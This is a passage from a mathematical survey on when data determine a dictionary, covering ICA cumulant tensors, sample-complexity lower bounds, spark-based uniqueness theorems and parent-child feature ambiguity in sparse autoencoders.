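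They left the stability of their algorithm to future work and noted that proving it seems to require a robust analysis of the method for finding rank-one matrices in a linear space. The smoothed analysis by Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues covers only spaces without rank-one matrices. Dastidar and colleagues list the case of spaces that contain them as an open problem, and it appears to remain open as of late 2026. Of the results from that autumn, Sivan's algorithm needs an exact tensor and Lovitz's theorem concerns exact ranks.

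Noise is less of an obstacle for fourth-order tensors, where Ma and colleagues gave the first robust analysis of overcomplete decomposition in the smoothed model. For third-order tensors with smoothed factors, the efficient algorithms proven to tolerate noise still handle at most $n$ terms.

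## When do the moments of the data determine the dictionary?

Sparse signals do not arrive as a tensor, but their moments form one. Suppose that the entries of the code are independent random variables, and write the model without noise as

$$y = As = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j a_j ,$$

where $y$ has $n$ coordinates. Statisticians call the $s_j$ sources, and they call the task of finding $A$ from samples of $y$ independent component analysis (ICA). Independence takes over the role of sparsity here, so the sources need not be sparse.

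### The cumulant tensor

The $d$-th cumulant $\kappa_d(X)$ of a random variable $X$ is the coefficient of $t^d/d!$ in the power series of $\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{tX}$. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. If $X$ has mean zero, the fourth is

$$\kappa_4(X) = \mathbb{E}X^4 - 3(\mathbb{E}X^2)^2 .$$

Cumulants of independent variables add up, whereas moments generally do not. For independent $X$ and $Y$ with mean zero, $\mathbb{E}(X+Y)^4$ contains the cross term $6\,\mathbb{E}X^2\,\mathbb{E}Y^2$, and subtracting three times the squared variance removes it. Multiplying $X$ by $c$ multiplies $\kappa_d(X)$ by $c^d$. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives both rules from the characteristic function. Applied to the projection $u \cdot y = \sum_j (a_j \cdot u)\, s_j$, they give

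$$\kappa_d(u \cdot y) = \sum_j \kappa_d(s_j)\,(a_j \cdot u)^d .$$

The values for all $u$ determine a symmetric tensor of order $d$,

$$\kappa_d(y) = \sum_{j=1}^m \lambda_j\, a_j^{\otimes d}, \qquad \lambda_j = \kappa_d(s_j),$$

so the atoms are the factors of this tensor. For $d = 2$ it is the covariance matrix, which has the rotation problem. For $d \ge 3$ the uniqueness theorems for tensors apply, as long as no $\lambda_j$ is zero. With $n = 100$, the theorem on generic symmetric tensors shows that the fourth cumulant determines up to 44,212 generic atoms.

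A simple sparse source is zero with probability $1-p$ and standard Gaussian otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}s^2 = p$ and $\mathbb{E}s^4 = 3p$, so

$$\kappa_4(s) = 3p - 3p^2 = 3p(1-p).$$

This is positive unless $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, and at $p = 1$ the source is Gaussian. Rescaling the source to unit variance turns the cumulant into $3(1-p)/p$, which is 297 for $p = 0.01$.

Other sparse sources can have a fourth cumulant of zero. Forré gives the example of a source that equals $a$ or $-a$ with probability $p$ each and is otherwise zero. Its fourth cumulant is $2pa^4(1-6p)$, which vanishes for $p = 1/6$, so its atom is missing from the fourth-order tensor. With $a = \sqrt3$ the source has unit variance and its sixth cumulant is $-6$, so the atom reappears at order six. Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that only Gaussian variables have finitely many non-zero cumulants. A non-Gaussian source with finite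 moments therefore contributes to tensors of arbitrarily high order.

### What the exact distribution determines

Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004 that, if no source is Gaussian, the distribution of $y$ determines the dictionary if and only if no two atoms are collinear. Collinear atoms must be excluded because they merge into one, as in $s_1 a + s_2 (2a) = (s_1 + 2s_2)\,a$. The theorem places no limit on the number of atoms, even in the plane. This requires the whole distribution, since a cumulant of fixed order $d$ in the plane is a symmetric tensor with only $d+1$ free entries and cannot determine arbitrarily many atoms.

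The proof compares two dictionaries through the logarithm of the characteristic function of $y$, which near $u = 0$ is a sum of terms $\psi_j(a_j \cdot u)$. Suppose the second dictionary contains an atom $b$ that is not collinear with any atom of the first. We equate the two sums and isolate the term of $b$. Shifting $u$ by a vector orthogonal to one of the other atoms, but not to $b$, leaves that other atom's term unchanged, so subtracting the original equation from the shifted one removes it. Repeating this for every other atom leaves an equation in which repeated differences of $b$'s function are zero. A continuous function with this property is a polynomial, and another form of Marcinkiewicz's theorem then implies that the source of $b$ is Gaussian, contrary to the assumption. Forré gives the full argument, following a 1973 book by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, and shows that the atoms remain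 determined when the data contain added Gaussian noise of unknown covariance.

If exactly one source is Gaussian, the atoms of the others are still determined. The Gaussian source contributes nothing to cumulants above the second, so its atom can be recovered only from the covariance matrix $\sum_j \sigma_j^2\, a_j a_j^T$, in which the variances $\sigma_j^2$ are also unknown. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) shows that a dictionary without collinear atoms is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if the span of the matrices $a_j a_j^T$ contains no matrix of the form $bb^T$ other than multiples of the $a_j a_j^T$ themselves.

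Their smallest counterexample has three atoms in the plane: $a_1 = (1,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1)$ and $a_3 = (1,1)$. For $b = (1,2)$,

$$bb^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = -a_1a_1^T + 2a_2a_2^T + 2a_3a_3^T ,$$

so the condition fails. To see the two dictionaries produce the same data, take independent variables $s_1, s_2$ with exponential distributions and $r_1, r_2$ with standard Gaussian distributions. Then

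$$s_1\,a_1 + (s_2 - r_1 + r_2)\,a_2 + (r_1 + r_2)\,a_3 = \begin{pmatrix} s_1 + r_1 + r_2 \\ s_2 + 2r_2 \end{pmatrix} = (s_1 + r_1)\,a_1 + s_2\,a_2 + r_2\,b .$$

The sources on the left are independent because $r_2 - r_1$ and $r_1 + r_2$ are independent Gaussians. Each side has exactly one Gaussian source, but its atom is $(1,1)$ on the left and $(1,2)$ on the right.

For generic dictionaries, Wang and Seigal turn the condition into a count. Almost every dictionary with at most $n(n-1)/2$ atoms is identifiable, and almost none with more than $n(n-1)/2 + 1$. For $n = 100$ the threshold is 4,950 atoms. At exactly $n(n-1)/2 + 1$ atoms the answer depends on $n$:

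| $n$ | Generic dictionary with $n(n-1)/2 + 1$ atoms |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | identifiable |
| 4, 5, 8, 9, … (remainder 0 or 1 after division by 4) | not identifiable |
| 6, 7, 10, 11, … (remainder 2 or 3) | identifiable with positive probability, and not identifiable with positive probability |

With this many atoms, the span contains $2^{n-1}$ symmetric matrices of rank one, up to scale, if we allow complex entries. For $n = 3$, these are the matrices of the four atoms. For $n = 4$, there are eight matrices but only seven atoms. Non-real matrices come in conjugate pairs, so the eighth matrix is real and gives another candidate atom. For $n = 6$, there are 32 matrices and 16 atoms, and the other 16 matrices may all be non-real.

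Within the threshold, the second and fourth cumulants are generically enough to find the dictionary if every non-Gaussian source has a non-zero fourth cumulant. Decomposing the fourth-order tensor gives the atoms of the non-Gaussian sources. The algorithm then searches the span of their matrices $a_ja_j^T$ and the covariance matrix for the one remaining rank-one matrix.

The counterexample depends on non-Gaussian sources that contain Gaussian noise, such as $s_2 - r_1 + r_2$. A source that is exactly zero with positive probability contains none, because after adding independent Gaussian noise every single value has probability zero. Forré calls sources without a Gaussian part Gaussian-free. If all the non-Gaussian sources are of this kind, a rival could only add Gaussian noise to them. Scaling the Gaussian source to unit variance, it would need

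$$a_m a_m^T = bb^T + \sum_{j<m} c_j\, a_j a_j^T, \qquad c_j \ge 0 .$$

The right-hand side has rank one only if every $c_j$ is zero and $b$ is collinear with $a_m$. Exactly sparse codes therefore rule out this kind of exchange for any number of atoms.

Identifiability always fails when two sources are Gaussian. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, so we can replace the atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$ by $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$ without changing the distribution of the data. The atoms of the non-Gaussian sources are still determined.

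### How many samples does a moment take?

An analyst has samples of $y$, not its distribution. Sparse sources have large fourth cumulants, but a finite sample estimates them poorly. Take the source above with $p = 0.01$, scaled to unit variance, so that it is a Gaussian of variance 100 one time in a hundred. Its fourth and eighth moments are

$$\mathbb{E}s^4 = \frac3p = 300, \qquad \mathbb{E}s^8 = \frac{105}{p^3} = 1.05 \cdot 10^8 .$$

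The average of $s^4$ over $N$ samples therefore has relative standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}s^8}{(\mathbb{E}s^4)^2} - 1\right)} = \sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{35}{3p} - 1\right)} .$$

For an error of 1%, $N$ must be $10^4 \cdot 1165.7$, or about 12 million samples. Only about 117,000 of these are non-zero, close to the 107,000 samples required for a Gaussian source. The required $N$ grows like $1/p$, so a source that is active one time in a thousand requires about 117 million samples.

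This calculation assumes that we observe the source directly, but in a mixture we have to estimate a whole tensor. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) says that estimating the full fourth cumulant takes on the order of $n^4$ samples, or about 810,000 for $n = 30$. In its benchmark with 10,000 samples, JADE, a standard algorithm that diagonalises matrices of fourth cumulants, came close to failing at that dimension. For $n = 768$ the same rule of thumb gives $3.5 \cdot 10^{11}$ samples. Part of this requirement comes from the method. *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2023) proves that no estimator based on optimising the sample kurtosis (the normalised fourth cumulant) achieves the best possible sample complexity, whatever algorithm is used.

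### A polynomial upper bound

Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a proven sample bound. It takes the $d$-th derivatives of $\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{iu\cdot y}$ at random points $u$ instead of at zero, where they would give the cumulants. At each point the result is

$$\sum_j \psi_j^{(d)}(a_j \cdot u)\; a_j^{\otimes d},$$

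where $\psi_j$ is again the logarithm of the characteristic function of $s_j$. Two points give two tensors with the same atoms and different weights. For $d = 4$, flattening them produces two matrices $(A \odot A)\,D\,(A \odot A)^T$ with different diagonal $D$, and an eigenvalue computation like Jennrich's algorithm recovers the vectors $a_j \otimes a_j$. Gaussian noise adds only a quadratic polynomial to the logarithm, so it disappears from derivatives of order three and higher.

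The weights vary with $u$ only if a source has non-zero cumulants above order $d$. The theorem therefore assumes that each source has a cumulant of size at least $\Delta$ at some order above $d$ and below a bound $k$. It also requires the columns of the Khatri–Rao power $A^{\odot d/2}$ to be linearly independent, which for $d = 4$ allows up to $n(n+1)/2$ atoms. The number of samples needed is polynomial in $m^k$, $1/\Delta$, $1/\varepsilon$, the moments of the sources and $1/\sigma_{\min}^k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $A^{\odot d/2}$. The smoothed tensor theorems bound $\sigma_{\min}$ from below after a random perturbation of the atoms.

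The fifth cumulant of a symmetric source is zero, so for $d = 4$ the relevant cumulant has order at least six and $k$ is at least seven. With 5,000 atoms in 100 dimensions, $m^k$ alone is about $8 \cdot 10^{25}$. *Max vs Min* (2014) calls such polynomial algorithms impractical even in moderately high dimension, and that assessment already applies to square dictionaries. The bound still shows which quantities control the difficulty. In the plane, for example, $A^{\odot d/2}$ has rank at most $d/2 + 1$, so ten atoms require $d \ge 18$ and an even larger $k$. The exponent grows with the number of atoms, so the bound stops being polynomial.

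### Exponential lower bounds in low dimension

No algorithm could avoid this growth in general. The first evidence came from mixtures of Gaussians, where each sample comes from one of several Gaussian distributions and the goal is to estimate their centres. *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Moitra and Valiant, 2010) constructs two mixtures on the line with at most $m$ components each. Every component has weight at least $1/(2m)$, and the parameters of the two mixtures differ by at least $1/(2m)$. But for large $m$ the $L^1$ distance between their densities, the integral of the absolute difference, is at most $e^{-m/30}$. Telling the mixtures apart with probability 3/4 therefore takes at least $e^{m/30}$ samples, which is about $3 \cdot 10^{14}$ for $m = 1{,}000$.

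The construction starts from a Gaussian of variance two, which is a continuous mixture of unit-variance Gaussians whose centres follow a standard Gaussian. Restricting the centres to multiples of $1/k$ barely changes the mixture, because each component is much wider than the gaps between centres. A mixture of about $k^2$ unit-variance Gaussians can therefore closely approximate the original Gaussian.

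Anderson, Belkin and colleagues (2013), in *The More, the Merrier*, showed that such pairs are common. Among $k^2$ random points in the $n$-dimensional unit cube there are, with high probability, two disjoint sets that serve as centres for mixtures of unit Gaussians at $L^1$ distance below

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,(k/\log k)^{1/n}\big).$$

For $k = 10{,}000$, $(k/\log k)^{1/n}$ is about 1,086 in one dimension, 33 in two and 2 in ten. The obstacle weakens as the dimension grows, and the same paper shows that in high dimension, mixtures with polynomially many components can be learned from polynomially many samples. *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (2017) extends the hardness result to random mixtures of $k$ Gaussians in up to a small constant times $\log k$ dimensions, which rules out polynomial smoothed guarantees in those dimensions.

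To carry the result over to ICA, Anderson and colleagues add up a random number of samples from a mixture. If that number has a Poisson distribution, the counts of samples from each component are independent Poisson variables. The sum therefore has the form $As$ plus noise, where $s$ holds the counts and the atoms are the component centres. Adding extra Gaussian noise makes the noise level the same for every sum. This gives two noisy ICA models whose dictionaries are disjoint sets of random unit vectors, but whose data have exponentially close distributions. No two atoms are collinear, so the exact theorem applies to both models.

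Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, found that the number of observations needed can grow exponentially with the number of sources, even without noise and with almost everything known in advance. They place $q$ atoms in the plane, $180/q$ degrees apart. The analyst knows the distribution of the sources and the spacing and length of the atoms, so only a common rotation is unknown. With ten sources of excess kurtosis four, finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with probability 75% takes at least about 60.3 million observations, and an explicit estimator needs at most about 15 billion. As the number of sources grows, each additional source eventually multiplies the requirement by a factor between about 4.6 and 10.7.

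Symmetry causes the difficulty. For three or more equally spaced atoms, $\sum_j (a_j \cdot u)^4$ has the same value for every unit vector $u$, so the fourth cumulant does not depend on the rotation, although it clearly shows that the data are not Gaussian. The same is true of all cumulants of order below $2q$, or below 20 for ten atoms. Known departures from equal spacing can make the rotation much easier to recover, because even the covariance matrix may then depend on it.

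Neural activations usually have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so none of these lower bounds applies to a whole dictionary of generic atoms. They would matter for a large group of atoms that lie in a common plane or another low-dimensional subspace.

### Are neural features independent?

The sample bound of Goyal and colleagues requires only that every $d$ of the sources be independent, but even pairwise independence is doubtful for neural network features. For example, a feature for Paris and one for France would tend to be active on the same text. *Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies correlated features as a cause of failure in narrow SAEs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many SAE atoms are active often, and that these tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair is collinear, and if each atom represents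 one sign of the same quantity, the two are never active together. ICA would merge them into one source that can be positive or negative.

Dependence can make atoms impossible to determine even when their sources are uncorrelated and far from Gaussian. Suppose that two sources are always active together, with probability $p$, and then take independent standard Gaussian values. For $u \cdot a_1 = v_1$ and $u \cdot a_2 = v_2$, their joint contribution to the fourth cumulant is

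$$3p(1-p)\,(v_1^4 + 2v_1^2v_2^2 + v_2^4) = 3p(1-p)\,(v_1^2+v_2^2)^2 ,$$

which does not change when we rotate the pair. The joint distribution of the two sources has the same symmetry, so no higher moment helps.

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, determined how far independence can be relaxed for square, invertible $A$. It is enough that the expected value of each source does not change when we learn the value of any one other source, provided the sources are sufficiently general. For the fourth cumulant, "sufficiently general" means that the sources have distinct fourth cumulants after scaling to unit variance, which excludes the pair above. In their simulations, enforcing full independence on sources that lack it could make the estimates worse.

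If the condition on expected values fails for even one pair, a single cumulant tensor of any order generically no longer determines $A$. SAE codes are typically non-negative, so when two features tend to be active together, the expected value of one is higher when the other is active, which violates the condition.

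## When does sparsity determine the dictionary?

Sparsity can sometimes replace the assumption of independent sources. If at most $k$ atoms are active at a time, the data lie in a union of $k$-dimensional subspaces, and the intersections of these subspaces can reveal the atoms. When $k = 2$, for example, the data lie in planes, one for each pair of atoms that occur together. The plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$ meets the plane of $a_1$ and $a_3$ in the line spanned by $a_1$. This works only if the atoms are independent enough for the planes to be distinct, and if enough different pairs occur.

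### Spark and unique codes

The spark of a dictionary $A$ is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is above $2k$, every $k$-sparse code is unique. The converse also holds, because if some $2k$ atoms are dependent, then $Av = 0$ for some non-zero $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Splitting these entries into two groups of at most $k$ gives $v = x - x'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are different $k$-sparse codes with $Ax = Ax'$.

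Any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet this condition only if $2k \le n$. When $2k \le n$, almost every dictionary meets it, and a single example is again enough to prove this. With 16,384 generic atoms in 2,048 dimensions, the spark is 2,049, so codes with up to 1,024 active atoms are unique.

Like generic uniqueness for tensors, this statement does not guarantee recovery from noisy data. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov point out in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (2006) that finding sparse representations is in general unstable. For example, two unit atoms at an angle of $0.01$ radians are linearly independent, but an error of length about $0.01$ turns one into the other and changes which atom appears active.

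The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. A dictionary has this property for sparsity $s$ and a constant $\delta < 1$ if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\| \le \|Ax\| \le (1+\delta)\,\|x\|$$

for every $s$-sparse $x$. Let $s = 2k$, and suppose that two $k$-sparse codes $x$ and $x'$ both reproduce a data vector to within $\eta$. Then $\|A(x-x')\| \le 2\eta$, so the codes differ by at most $2\eta/(1-\delta)$. The spark condition guarantees only that $\|A(x-x')\|$ is not zero.

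Both conditions are hard to check. Deciding whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, and a direct check for 16,384 atoms and $k = 32$ would test about $4 \cdot 10^{180}$ sets of 64 atoms. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two unit atoms, is easy to compute, and the spark is above $2k$ if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. For $k = 32$, this requires $\mu$ to be below $0.0159$. But among any 16,384 unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions, some pair has an inner product of at least $0.0207$ in absolute value, so no dictionary of this size can pass the coherence test.

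### Unique dictionaries from exact data

If $A$ is unknown, the data must also determine the subspaces. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples can be enough for a dictionary of $m$ atoms with spark above $2k$. Their theorem requires at least $k+1$ samples on every possible support of size $k$, where the support of a code is the set of atoms active in it. Any $k+1$ codes with the same support must span $k$ dimensions, and $k+1$ codes with different supports must span $k+1$. The same conditions must hold for any alternative dictionary and its codes, and an analyst cannot ensure this in advance.

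*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) drops every condition on the rival except that it has $m$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes. Its first theorem constructs one set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes that works for every dictionary with spark above $2k$. The proof begins with the samples on one support $S$. Their rival codes have at most $\binom{m}{k}$ different supports, so if there are more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, some $k$ of them share a rival support $S'$. These $k$ samples are linearly independent and lie in the span of both the atoms in $S$ and the rival atoms in $S'$, so the two spans are equal. Intersecting such subspaces then gives spaces of dimension $k-1$, $k-2$ and so on down to single lines, as in the permutation lemma for Kruskal's theorem.

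Random codes need fewer samples. If $A$ is fixed and $k+1$ codes are drawn at random on each support, the dictionary is unique with probability one. This is because $k+1$ samples are almost surely linearly dependent only if they come from the same support. A support in a competing dictionary can therefore hold at most $k+1$ samples, and the total count forces each to hold exactly the samples of one true support. With ten atoms and two active, this theorem needs 135 samples, compared with 4,050 for the first theorem.

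Hillar and Sommer also prove a generic version, in which the codes are drawn first and the dictionary is then unique for all $A$ outside a set of measure zero. In all three theorems, any learning algorithm that reproduces the data exactly with $m$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes must have found the true dictionary.

### A theorem for noisy data

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended these results to noisy data and smaller collections of supports. Their theorem concerns a dictionary $A$ with $m$ atoms and a family $H$ of supports of size $k$, under three conditions:

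1. Every atom belongs to the same number $r$ of supports in $H$, and the supports that contain a given atom have no other atom in common. The second part is the singleton intersection property.
2. For any two supports in $H$, all the atoms in their union are linearly independent.
3. The data include more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ codes on each support in $H$, and any $k$ of the codes on one support are independent.

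For a matrix $M$, let $L_j(M)$ be the smallest singular value of any $j$ of its columns, divided by $\sqrt j$. Consider any dictionary $B$ with $m$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes that reproduces every exact data vector $Ax_i$ to within $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon < L_2(A)/C_1$, there are a permutation matrix $P$ and an invertible diagonal matrix $D$ such that

$$\|A_j - (BPD)_j\| \le C_1\,\varepsilon$$

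for every atom $A_j$. The constant is

$$C_1 = \frac{(r+1)\,\max_j \|A_j\|}{(1-\xi)\,\min_{S \in H} L_k(AX_S)} ,$$

where the columns of $X_S$ are the codes on support $S$. The number $\xi$, between zero and one, depends on the angles between the subspaces that belong to the supports. It is zero for orthonormal atoms and approaches one as these subspaces become harder to tell apart.

If each measurement has an error of length at most $\eta$ and the analyst fits the measurements to within $\eta$, then $\varepsilon = 2\eta$. When the spark is above $2k$ and $\varepsilon < L_{2k}(A)/C_1$, the codes are stable too. After reordering and rescaling, the absolute errors in the entries of $x_i$ add up to at most

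$$\frac{1 + C_1\|x_i\|_1}{L_{2k}(A) - C_1\varepsilon}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $\|x_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

The theorem is easiest to interpret for $k = 1$. Suppose the data are the unit atoms themselves, each observed once. Garfinkle and Hillar show that $C_1 = 1$ is enough in this case, so the error in an atom is no larger than the error in the data. The permitted error $L_2(A)$ is half the distance between the two closest atoms, with their signs chosen to minimize that distance. This limit is sharp, because a single atom at the midpoint would fit both with exactly that error.

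For larger $k$, the constant $C_1$ gets worse as the number of samples grows. Suppose ten orthonormal atoms are arranged in a circle and $H$ contains the ten pairs of neighbours. The theorem needs 46 samples on each pair, or 460 in total. All 46 samples for a pair lie in one plane, so two of them are within four degrees of parallel. An alternative factorization could assign these two samples to the same support, and they would determine the plane poorly. If the data vectors have unit length, $C_1$ is therefore at least 88, and the permitted $\varepsilon$ is at most $0.008$.

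### How many samples do the theorems need?

Now suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 atoms, of which 32 are active at a time. There are

$$\binom{16{,}384}{32} \approx 2.7 \cdot 10^{99}$$

possible supports. Even a trillion samples would reach at most $10^{12}$ of them, so no data set can meet a condition that requires samples on every support.

Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires far fewer supports. If the atoms are arranged in a circle, the $m$ runs of $k$ consecutive atoms satisfy the first condition. If $k = \sqrt m$, the atoms fit into a square grid, and its $2k$ rows and columns are enough, because a row and a column share only one atom. For the larger dictionary, we can use 16 grids of $32 \times 32$ atoms, which have 1,024 rows and columns in total. No smaller family works, because for $k \ge 2$ each atom must belong to at least two supports.

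The number of samples barely benefits, because each support still needs more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ of them:

| Guarantee | Supports needed | Samples for $m = 16{,}384$, $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes, exact data (Hillar and Sommer) | all | $9 \cdot 10^{100}$ |
| One set of codes for every dictionary, exact data (Hillar and Sommer) | all | $2 \cdot 10^{200}$ |
| Noisy data, consecutive runs (Garfinkle and Hillar) | 16,384 | $1.4 \cdot 10^{105}$ |
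| Noisy data, rows and columns of grids (Garfinkle and Hillar) | 1,024 | $9 \cdot 10^{103}$ |

With $8 \cdot 10^{100}$ samples in a 32-dimensional subspace, at least one set of 32 samples must be almost linearly dependent. The formula for $C_1$ then limits the permitted noise $\varepsilon$ to less than $10^{-101}$ times the length of the longest data vector, whichever family of supports we use.

These numbers are so large because the proof allows rival codes on any of the $\binom{m}{k}$ supports. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a polynomial number of samples is enough if the rival codes use only polynomially many supports. If they used only 1,024 supports, 31,745 samples on each true support would suffice, or about 33 million in total. An analyst can check this assumption by counting the supports of the learned codes. In simulations with small families of supports, the probability of success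 approached one with a small fraction of the samples that the theorem requires.

A smaller $r$ also helps when the analyst doesn't know the number of atoms. If the learned dictionary has $s$ extra atoms, and $s < m/(r-1)$, the theorem still guarantees recovery of $m - (r-1)s$ true atoms, provided the sample requirement is adjusted to the larger dictionary. With 500 extra atoms, the theorem guarantees 15,884 of the 16,384 true atoms for the grids, where $r = 2$, but only 884 for the consecutive runs, where $r = 32$.

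### Parent and child atoms

The singleton intersection property can fail for ordinary concepts. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) uses "comma" and "punctuation mark" as an example of features at different levels of abstraction. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a comma atom $c$ would be active only when its parent, the punctuation atom $p$, is also active.

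Suppose that both atoms always have coefficient one. Then commas give the data vector $p + c$, and other punctuation marks give $p$. The true dictionary $\{p,\, c\}$ uses two atoms for a comma and one for any other mark, whereas $\{p,\, p+c\}$ uses one atom for each. Choosing the dictionary with the sparsest codes therefore gives the wrong one. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients, a common choice for SAEs, also favors the wrong dictionary. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors and we rescale $p + c$ to unit length, the penalty for a comma is $2$ with the true dictionary but only $\sqrt2$ with the wrong one.

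Varying the coefficients does not solve the problem. For every number $t$,

$$x_p\,p + x_c\,c = (x_p - t\,x_c)\,p + x_c\,(c + t\,p) .$$

Since $p$ is active whenever $c$ is, the new code activates no additional atoms. Replacing $c$ with $c + tp$ therefore reproduces every data vector exactly with codes that are at least as sparse, whatever other atoms are active. The data determine the direction of $p$ and the plane that contains both atoms, but not the direction of $c$ within that plane. Non-negative codes have the same ambiguity, because the coefficient $x_p - t\,x_c$ stays positive for negative $t$.

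The equation holds for all vectors $p$ and $c$, so no perturbation of the atoms can remove the ambiguity. If noise turns them into $\tilde p$ and $\tilde c$, the dictionary $\{\tilde p,\, \tilde p + \tilde c\}$ fits the new data just as well. For tensors, smoothing works when the exceptional factors form a set of measure zero, which a random shift almost surely avoids. Here *every* dictionary is exceptional, because the ambiguity comes from which atoms are active together, and perturbing the atoms does not change that.

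Garfinkle and Hillar's generic result has the same limitation. They prove that almost all dictionaries and coefficients give a stable representation, but only for a fixed family of supports with the singleton intersection property. Wang and colleagues prove that an SAE with a certain ordered training objective recovers the true dictionary exactly if the spark is large enough. They infer that the dictionary is unique from the spark condition alone, but the case of parent and child atoms shows that this step also needs a condition on the supports.

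Occasional samples containing only the child are not always enough for sparsity to determine the dictionary. Suppose that all coefficients are one and that, among 31 samples, 20 contain only $p$, ten contain both atoms and one contains only $c$. The true dictionary needs $20 + 20 + 1 = 41$ non-zero coefficients. The rival, which has $p+c$ in place of $c$, needs $20 + 10 + 2 = 32$, with the isolated $c$ written as $(p+c) - p$. Of these two dictionaries, the true one gives sparser codes only if $c$ appears alone more often than with $p$. If codes had to be non-negative, the rival could not reproduce the isolated $c$ exactly, but it would make an error on only one sample in 31.

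### Adding randomness to the supports

A dictionary counterpart of smoothing would have to perturb the supports. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) study such a model in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*. An adversary chooses the supports of most samples, but a small fraction have random supports. The adversary may see the random supports before choosing the rest, and the algorithm does not know which samples have random supports. The non-zero coefficients are independent and symmetric, for example $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

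If 32 of 16,384 atoms are active at random, a support that contains $c$ omits $p$ with probability 99.8%, so the random samples separate parent from child. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give an algorithm that recovers the dictionary in polynomial time if the atoms are sufficiently incoherent and $k$ is at most about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors and a penalty for overcompleteness. The algorithm tolerates a small error in each sample, and the fraction of samples that are random affects only how many samples it needs. But if commas are punctuation marks by definition, no text produces the random samples that contain $c$ without $p$.

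Independent signs can also replace random supports. If the coefficients are random signs, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that polynomially many samples determine the dictionary when two conditions hold:

- the dictionary has the restricted isometry property for sparsity up to $n$ divided by a power of $\log m$;
- every three atoms are active together in at least an inverse polynomial fraction of the samples.

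There are about $7 \cdot 10^{11}$ triples of 16,384 atoms, and a sample with 32 active atoms contains 4,960 of them. Including every triple once therefore takes at least about 150 million samples, which is realistic compared with covering all $10^{99}$ possible supports. Covering every pair is not enough, since Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan construct data that contain every pair but do not determine the dictionary.

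The proof tests a candidate direction $z$ by taking its inner products with the data. If $z$ is an atom, these are close to $0$ when the atom is inactive and close to $1$ or $-1$ when it is active. For any other direction, intermediate values also occur. Testing a fine grid of directions finds all the atoms, but this takes exponential time.

Parent and child atoms can satisfy the triple condition, because $c$ may occur with every pair of other atoms as long as $p$ is active too. The test then rejects the rival atom in the direction of $p + c$, which has an inner product of about $0.71$ with a sample that contains only $p$ if $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular. The method relies on knowing that the coefficients are random signs, as well as on sparsity. A version for coefficients of varying size requires each atom to appear in some samples without any of a small set of other atoms, which parent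 and child atoms violate. The non-negative codes of a typical SAE fit neither version, because their values are not symmetric.

### What a trained network preserves

The theorems so far assume that the data are sparse combinations of atoms. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training produces activations of this form. In their sparse setting, each input is an invertible function of a hidden code $x$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The label probabilities are the softmax of $U^*A^*x$ for some matrix $U^*$ and an $n \times m$ matrix $A^*$, so they depend on $x$ only through $A^*x$. A network maps the input to activations and predicts the label through a linear readout.

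Zhou and Klindt prove that if the network has at least $n$ activations and reaches the lowest possible prediction error, then the part of the activations that the readout uses equals $Ax$ for some matrix $A$ with the same null space as $A^*$. The columns of the two matrices therefore have the same linear dependencies, so the matrices have the same spark. If the spark is above $2k$, different $k$-sparse codes give different values of $Ax$, so anyone who knows $A$ can recover the codes from the activations.

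Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not show that the activations determine $A$. Their abstract describes the result as "enabling sparse dictionary learning to perfectly recover individual latents", but such recovery requires a separate uniqueness theorem with a condition on the supports. A parent atom $p$ and a child atom $c$ can meet all of Zhou and Klindt's assumptions. The network would then preserve the codes, but an analyst who saw only the activations could not tell $c$ from $c + p$.

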